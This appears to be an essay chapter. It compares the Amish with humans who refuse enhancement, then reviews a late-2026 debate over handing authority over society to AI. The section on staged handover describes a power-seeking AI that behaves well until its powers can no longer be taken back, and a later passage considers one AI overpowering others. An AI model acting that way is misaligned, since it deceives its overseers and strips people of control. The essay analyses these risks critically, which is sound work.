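The Amish are Christian communities, mostly in the United States, that travel by horse and buggy. Each congregation accepts some new technologies and restricts those it decides would weaken its life together. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017. Their number doubles about every twenty years, because couples have five or more children on average and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults.

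The Amish have kept a distinctive way of life, and grown in number, inside one of the richest and most technologically advanced societies in history. That society's wealth still affects them. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that high land prices around Lancaster County in Pennsylvania, the largest settlement, drive families to other states. Those families could find cheaper land elsewhere, but humans might not be able to if far richer AI successors wanted land everywhere.

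The Amish also depend on exemptions that other people grant. The best known began in Wisconsin, where a court fined three fathers $5 each for taking their children out of school after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents, accepting that high school would threaten the Amish way of life, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* also describes an exemption from military service if there is a draft.

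Congress has also excused the Amish from Social Security and Medicare taxes, which pay for pensions and health care, because their faith forbids them to accept the benefits. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), the exemption covers the self-employed and employees of members of the same sect. An Amish carpenter with an outside employer still pays 7.65 percent of his wages for benefits he will never claim. The protection is weakest for those who have to earn a living in the faster society, and their number will grow if land prices push more Amish off farms.

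States can withdraw exemptions. New York let parents refuse school vaccinations on religious grounds until 2019, when it changed the law after a measles outbreak. Officials later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. In June 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the schools for a second time in *Miller v. McDonald*. The Amish had argued that they were few and lived apart. The court answered that the legislature was worried about precisely such schools, where almost nobody is vaccinated, and that diseases had recently spread in some Amish communities. It said the Wisconsin case was different because the vaccine law does not affect what children learn.

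Wooten (2026) notes in *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* that the case may return to the Supreme Court. But NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* reports that on 3 December 2026 the justices turned down a Maine father who wanted a similar exemption for his son, though two of them would have granted it. Outsiders tolerated the Amish refusal while they thought it harmed nobody else. AI successors might similarly tolerate unmodified humans until they saw them as a danger, perhaps because a human laboratory could release a virus or build a rival AI.

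In some ways the Amish have an easier position than unmodified humans would. Their neighbours are the same species and share much of their religion. The US constitution protects that religion, the army defends them, and hospitals will treat them. In return they have given up most of their influence over the country, where they are about one person in 800. They are good evidence that a community can refuse technology and flourish, but they have done it by letting others make the large decisions.

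### Who pays for staying human

Refusing a technology gets harder as more people accept it. Someone without a mobile phone in 1995 missed a convenience, but today the same person would have trouble using some banks or paying for parking. The Amish make refusal easier by doing it together. An Amish farmer without a car has neighbours, a school and a church close enough to reach by buggy, and members help one another when a barn burns down. An office worker who was the only one among her colleagues to decline an implant would get no such help.

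If society leaves everyone free to change, the people who refuse will lose wages and influence, and perhaps decades of life if the treatments they decline also slow ageing. If a government restricts enhancement to protect them, people who wanted it will go without, including some who are ill. Uploads would lose their privacy under the rules in *3. Uploading*. Limits on AI capability, which OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, would disadvantage everyone whom a stronger system could have helped. A tax on the gains from enhancement could compensate those who refuse, but only if the people who gained agreed to the tax or couldn't prevent it.

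Children would live with the disadvantages without having chosen them. Justice William Douglas dissented in the Wisconsin case because the Court had weighed the interests of the parents and the state but not those of the children. An adult may turn down a treatment that would let her live to 200. If she raises her daughter in a reserve where nobody offers it, she makes much the same decision for her daughter, who might have wanted to be a mathematician among the faster minds.

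A fair community would have to tell its children about the outside world and let them leave, which could threaten its survival. If the outside world offered centuries of healthy life and 60 percent of the children left, even Amish couples with five children would barely replace themselves.

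## The dispute over handing control to AI, October to December 2026

In the last three months of 2026, writers, researchers and heads of AI companies argued over whether humans should deliberately transfer authority over society to AI. Such a transfer is a *handover*, and people in the industry began to call support for it *handoverism*. It would put all of humanity in a position similar to that of the Amish, who let other people make the country's large decisions and ask to be excused from some of the results. People could debate a handover beforehand and turn it down, whereas the buyers and voters in the supermarket example lost control without anyone proposing it.

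### Alexander's case, and five ways to do it

Scott Alexander, who had hoped for a superintelligent "gardener" in *Meditations on Moloch*, defended handing control to AI in the October essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, the first part of a series on handoverism, that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism. Successionists want AI to rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists want people to keep putting their own interests first, and think that aligned AI systems in control may serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

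On this view, government is a service. People let surgeons operate on them because surgeons do it better than they could, and few feel diminished by this. If people mainly want peace, prosperity and honest courts from a government, they have a reason to employ whoever or whatever provides these best. The argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious, and someone who cares only about humans could accept it. This makes it harder to dismiss than Shiller's or Sutton's case for replacement.

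Alexander offers five versions, which Parekh places on a scale that begins with human control as it is today. The first four names suggest different ways of dividing power:

- *Kemalist AI* recalls Turkey, where the army saw itself as guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk had founded. Politicians governed from day to day, but the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI guardian of this kind would leave ordinary politics to humans and step in if they broke certain basic rules.
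- *President Claude* puts Anthropic's model in an office that a human now holds, presumably with a constitution, a legislature and courts around it.
- *Parliament of Angels* suggests several benevolent AI systems that share power and have to agree.
- *Night Watchman* borrows the philosophers' term for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them.
- *God* has no limits. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit".

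Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last of these, though she is not certain she has understood him correctly. Parekh also describes it as his preferred vision.

Even the limited roles carry a lot of power. The Turkish army decided for itself when the republic was in danger. Elected governments eventually brought it under control, but its officers were human and needed the state for pay and recruits. A night watchman that prevented every war would need more force than all the world's armies, and would have to decide whether building a rival AI counted as aggression. An AI president could in theory lose the next election, but the company that trained the model might be able to change the president's character between elections, and many voters would get their news from the same model.

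The members of a parliament of AI systems could correct one another. If each of five systems is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong on less than 1 percent. But if all five learned from much the same data and make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong on 10 percent, no better than a single system.

The godlike version depends heavily on people having already established that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo asks how they could ever do that. If they have, Alexander's conclusion follows fairly easily, since a fully aligned AI would presumably leave people any decisions they really ought to make for themselves. But developers seem likely to have only AI that is probably aligned, and the conclusion offers little guidance on what to do with it.

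Teslo found it hard to learn what a handover would look like in practice. She regards *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the best-known people in AI safety, as the most concrete account. Any such plan has to specify who tests the AI, who agrees to the handover on humanity's behalf, which powers the AI receives first and what would make people stop the handover.

An obvious precaution is to hand over control in stages, starting with minor powers and continuing only if the AI uses them well. This would catch an incompetent AI, or one with bad aims and little foresight. It would work much less well against an AI that wanted power and could plan, because it would have good reason to behave well until people could no longer take the powers back. Its good conduct in the early stages would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

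### Ball on a consensus that few people like

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that most of the AI industry now expects machines to become more intelligent than people and gradually take over running companies and governments. He called this a "silent consensus" and said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He said he despised it.

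Ball's evidence against inevitability is that displacement has been slow. He argued that a person who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, if told about today's AI systems, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there now is and a much greater loss of human power. This counts against the view that capable AI would push people aside at once, but it is weaker evidence about where things will end. In some economic models of automation, such as Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can rise at first and collapse later, so a healthy labour market today is equally consistent with gradual disempowerment and with Ball's view. The share of important decisions that people still make, and could still reverse, would be a better test of the two views than the unemployment rate.

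Ball admitted that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies started to outcompete companies run by people, many of the basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. His objection to handover therefore rests partly on a forecast that this will not happen.

OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views were Ball's own. Ball predicts a run of overlapping, urgent problems, beginning with the security flaws that AI systems had just found in the core infrastructure of the internet, and expects governments to make much of their AI policy while dealing with them. He said this to explain why he wanted to discuss the longer term, but it also suggests how a handover might start. If AI systems find flaws faster than engineers can review the repairs, a government will be tempted to let AI make the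 repairs without review, and this arrangement could outlast the emergency, as emergency powers often do.

Ball wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities, and hopes for "a man expanded" rather than a transhuman. He complains that the industry has no positive vision of how future institutions would work, but in his lecture he described an attitude more than he designed an institution.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the alignment researcher Jan Leike denied that there is a consensus and disavowed the view.

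### Survival without a say

In *Handing over humanity*, published on 11 November, Teslo objected to a future that many people had described to her as success, in which humans survive in comfort and an AI decides where their civilisation goes. She could not see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also found no satisfying answer to how people who no longer worked would remain useful to one another.

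The argument about consent does not depend on whether an AI would govern well. A few thousand people in one region are building systems that some of them expect to rule everybody, and nobody has asked the other eight billion people whether they agree. A handover is a plan to change who governs, and people normally expect a say in that. A handoverist can reply that no generation consented to the industrial revolution either, but the factory owners of 1800 did not set out to replace parliaments.

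Teslo also told *The New York Times*, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that earlier technology companies promised people more agency, while this is the first time the stated goal has been to reduce it. She said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. If she is right about them, their sense of inevitability comes from the lack of an agreement that everyone would keep, and a government could supply one.

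A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, replied that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle. In his view, willingness to work with machines and bet on their future has been the best predictor of success for any organisation over the last few decades, and organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever they intend. This is the argument from competition again, applied to companies in 2026. It is a good guide to what will happen under the current rules, but not under different ones.

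### Zhou on permanent losers

On 25 November the writer Jack Despain Zhou, who was about to become a father, wrote, "I do not consent." In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) argues that perfect alignment is impossible because there is no single will for an AI to align with. He sees every person, group and AI system as a coalition of wills struggling for control. No settlement can satisfy them all, he argues, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He concludes that no single power can be trusted with authority over everyone.

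Voting theory supports the first part of this. Suppose three families have to decide what to do with a valley.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | Farm | Forest | Town |
| Second family | Forest | Town | Farm |
| Third family | Town | Farm | Forest |

Of three families in a valley, two prefer a farm to a forest, two prefer a forest to a town, and two prefer a town to a farm. An AI told to do what the majority wants would have no stable answer, however intelligent it was, because the majority's preferences form a cycle. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Zhou denies that anyone has such a volition, and more knowledge would not necessarily remove the cycle in the families' preferences.

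This does not show that every ruler would be equally bad. All three families might hate the idea of flooding the valley, and an AI could at least rule that out. Human governments also have to choose between the farm, the forest and the town, and they leave losers too, but the losers of an election can try again in four years. Zhou's best argument is therefore that AI rule would be permanent, and it would be much weaker against an AI government that voters could dismiss.

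He also thinks people are already giving up control of their minds. He keeps finding Claude's phrasing in conference slides, in videos and in the articles that serious people send him, and describes many individual voices collapsing into one. His own style is distinctive enough that Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him from his unpublished essays, or from as few as ten or twelve messages in a conversation. He takes some pride in this, although it means he can no longer write anonymously. He accepts that AI can help people make real art, and names some people who use it that way.

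This also matters for consent. If a society held a referendum on handover and most voters had formed their opinions with the help of two or three AI models, the result would partly reflect how those models presented the subject. Even neutral models could have this effect if they all raised the same considerations.

Zhou believes the only future worth building is one that allows people to perfect themselves, rather than one that solves all their problems for them. He describes a friend who asked Claude to improve the fastest computer-assisted run through the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never attempted a run of the game, but had a world record within a couple of days. Agar would say the friend had obtained the external good, the record, without the internal one. But Zhou's ideal has the same limit as Agar's. Striving matters much less when the aim is to cure a sick child, so the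 ideal alone is not enough to determine which decisions people should keep.

### Anthropic and its rivals

On the day Zhou's essay appeared, Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cites people familiar with internal discussions as saying that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, withholding control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer.

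Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might lead research groups and give orders to humans, and described a possible future economy in which AI systems distributed resources to people based on what the systems thought it made sense to reward. He has also said that humans will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide less well. A company slide several years old, which came out during litigation, described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

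Amodei rejected the report within hours. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He opposes handing government to AI, but he thinks that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases, because this will save many lives. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

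The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful. A task in this sense has an aim that people chose and a result that they can judge, while governing includes choosing the aims and imposing that choice on people who disagree. Independent central banks show how the distinction can work. Their experts set interest rates without asking voters, but in many countries an elected parliament sets the bank's goal, such as low inflation, and can change the law if it dislikes the results. An AI could do the bank's job on the same terms.

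Some of Amodei's examples are hard to classify as either tasks or governing. Designing a drug is a task, but deciding which human contributions deserve a reward looks much more like governing, although he offered that as one possibility and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. An autonomous weapon carries out a task when an officer chooses its target, but if it chooses targets itself, it decides who dies. Many small tasks can also add up to governing, as they did in the supermarket example. To apply the distinction, somebody therefore has to keep checking whether people can still change the aims.

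Ten days later, Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argued that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Mowshowitz disagrees with Williams about Amodei himself. He thinks the rejection matches what Amodei has consistently said in public, and doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, ever went through full corporate approval.

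A colleague's expectation of a handover is poor evidence of what Amodei wants, since people can expect a handover and dislike it. But his sincerity may matter less than Williams supposes, because competition can push a company towards a handover that its head honestly opposes. Outsiders would learn more from watching whether Anthropic ever slows its automated research, as Amodei says might make sense, than from guessing at his private beliefs.

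He made a similar demand of his rivals, accusing them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. By then Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not be content with handing society over to AI, and Sam Altman had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" in the Axios report mostly refers to OpenAI. He also finds the report's framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI coding tool already lets it make some decisions.

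All the companies have commercial reasons to distance themselves from handing control to AI. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing decisions to AI feeds a public backlash. Anthropic had gone public the week before Amodei's statement, and its share price fell below the offering price on the day he made it.

OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* sets out principles for the company's work on the subject. One is that human political, social and economic institutions should keep the primary role in directing world affairs. Another is that individuals should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if this sometimes reduces security or economic growth. Under these principles, people should decide even though they may decide worse than AI, which directly answers the argument that AI should be given control because it would make better decisions. The document doesn't specify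 how much worse the decisions could get before OpenAI would change its position.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Both said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

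A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, if a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity on an agreed text.

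Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and that a company could stay above the limit while training its model to be much better at planning or hacking.

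Whatever the measure, the idea behind the limits is sensible. People can check the work of a mind slightly better than their own, especially with help from weaker AI systems they already trust, but they may be unable to check the work of one that is vastly better. Limits would give people time to improve their checking. They would also have to bind every company able to build such systems, including those in China. That is in tension with another of OpenAI's stated principles, that collective action against AI risks should be as narrow and modest as possible.

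In his essay of 4 December, Mowshowitz writes that every alternative to handover he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies, whose position he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan," know that people do not want a handover, have no better solution, and talk about doing something democratic in the hope that somebody will think of one.

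His main example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose post he calls excellent for its type. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak says this will not work on the present course, because it requires a cap on the rate of progress and he knows of no good way to set or enforce one. Parekh hopes for billions of AI systems working for eight billion people instead of one that rules them. But people with loyal AI delegates would still compete with one another, and the faster delegates would have the advantage.

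Mowshowitz's objection is serious for anyone who wants both superintelligence and permanent human control. If companies, armies or countries gain by giving their AI more authority, those that hold back will lose ground unless something restrains the others. Wang and Altman have said what they oppose, but that will not remove the pressure to hand over authority.

The objection does not apply while the proposed limits hold, because nobody would then be building superintelligence, which is the exception Mowshowitz allows. The difficulty returns at the last limit, where "adequate safeguards" might mean trusting an AI that people can no longer check.

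Handing control to AI also has a stability problem. Suppose the United States and China each had a superintelligence, and each offered to let its own system govern the world. One of them would have to give way, or both would have to agree on a shared system and verify that neither had tampered with it. That seems at least as difficult as agreeing not to build such systems. No negotiation would be needed if one AI overpowered the others, but then most of humanity would have been conquered without having agreed to hand over control.

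Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research wants the US government to require reports on how much AI companies have automated their own research. This smaller step would help whichever side is right, because a country can hardly decide whether to hand over control if it does not know how much it has already given up.

### How many people support it

Parekh reports an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Teslo based this personal estimate on conversations, not a survey. It includes both people who welcome rule by a benevolent AI and people who are resigned to it as a way to avoid something worse.

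Williams has already changed the figure in retelling it, writing that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community *supports* handover. If 35 percent hold some version of the view but half of those are merely resigned to it, about 17 percent support it in the ordinary sense. Ball told Axios that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people do not always think it is good.

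Williams describes handing control to AI as extremely unpopular with the public but mainstream within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members in AI safety. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority said they would reject living happily as the pets of AI systems that made almost every decision and left people very little work.

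That result is consistent with the poll in which Americans rejected Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, but neither poll measures opposition to handover in general. Few people like to think of themselves as pets, and a question about "a government that uses AI to make fairer decisions" would probably get much more support, though it describes something similar. The pet question also comes closest to Alexander's godlike version, and people who reject that might accept a night watchman that only prevented wars, or an AI president with a four-year term. Pollsters would learn more by asking about each arrangement separately and specifying whether voters could reverse it.

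Politicians have begun to take sides too. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that in the Book of Genesis God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

### From deciding better to having the right to decide

Mills reports an argument from inside Anthropic for handing control to AI. It depends on two premises, that AI will make better decisions than people and that whoever makes better decisions should make them.

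Self-driving cars are a good case for the first premise because their safety is easy to measure. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. If self-driving cars covered 300 million miles without a fatal crash, statisticians could be about 95 percent confident that they were no more dangerous. Nobody can test an AI government 300 million times, and people who disagree about what a government is for would disagree about which tests it had passed. Passengers in a self-driving car also still choose where it goes, and one crash doesn't affect every car, while a bad world government could harm everyone at once.

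The second premise fails for individuals. A surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but must not perform it if a competent adult refuses. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows what others should do has the right to make them do it.

A handoverist can answer that governments are different, because they constantly bind people who did not agree. That is true, and a fair vote to hand over power would have some legitimacy. But an ordinary vote binds people only until the next one. The median age of the world's population is about 31, so within forty years or so, most people alive would have been born after a vote to hand over power permanently, and would be living under a government that their parents chose and they could not remove.

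Deciding for oneself may also have value apart from the results. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that even under a perfectly good despot, people would stop learning about their common affairs and become passive, because they had no say in them. He may have been wrong, since people might put their energy into families, sports or art instead. Even then, they would gradually lose the ability to notice if the ruler went wrong.

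Insisting on human decisions could still lead to deaths, and people who insist on them should say how many deaths they would accept. But people can get most of the benefit by taking an AI's advice and keeping the right to refuse it. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 990 are good and 10 are bad. Human ministers wrongly reject about 50 of the good ones (5 percent) and catch 5 of the bad ones (half). Their veto is worth having if a bad decision does more than ten times as much harm as a good one does good. It may well be worth having for decisions about going to war, but probably not for choosing bus routes.

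By the same calculation, if the ministers caught only one of the ten bad recommendations, a bad decision would have to do about fifty times as much harm before the veto was worth keeping. Humans who no longer understand the advice therefore have less reason to keep the final say, and those who want to keep it have a strong reason to stay competent.

Permanence changes the calculation most. Suppose a year of human government is worth 60, a year under an aligned AI 100 and a year under a misaligned one nothing, and that people are 90 percent sure their AI is aligned. Over the next thousand years:

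- handing over at once is worth 0.9 × 100 × 1,000 = 90,000;
- waiting twenty years to find out for certain, and handing over only if the AI is aligned, is worth 20 × 60 + 980 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60) = 95,280.

Waiting is the better choice even though it delays a probable improvement. If the research never mistook an aligned AI for a misaligned one, it would justify waiting as long as it had more than about a one-in-ten chance of exposing a misaligned one. People would have less need to wait if they could dismiss the AI later, because they could then correct a mistake.

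The comparison assumes that nothing terrible happens during the twenty years. If the chance that humans would destroy themselves or a worse AI would take over in that time were above about 5.5 percent, handing over at once would become the better choice. Many people in the industry put the risk of disaster well above that, which probably explains why some of them regard rule by a benevolent AI as a relief. If so, they accept a handover because it is dangerous to have many groups racing to build superintelligence, and their view has little to do with how well an AI would govern. An enforced limit on building superintelligence would reduce the same danger without requiring anyone to give up the right to decide.
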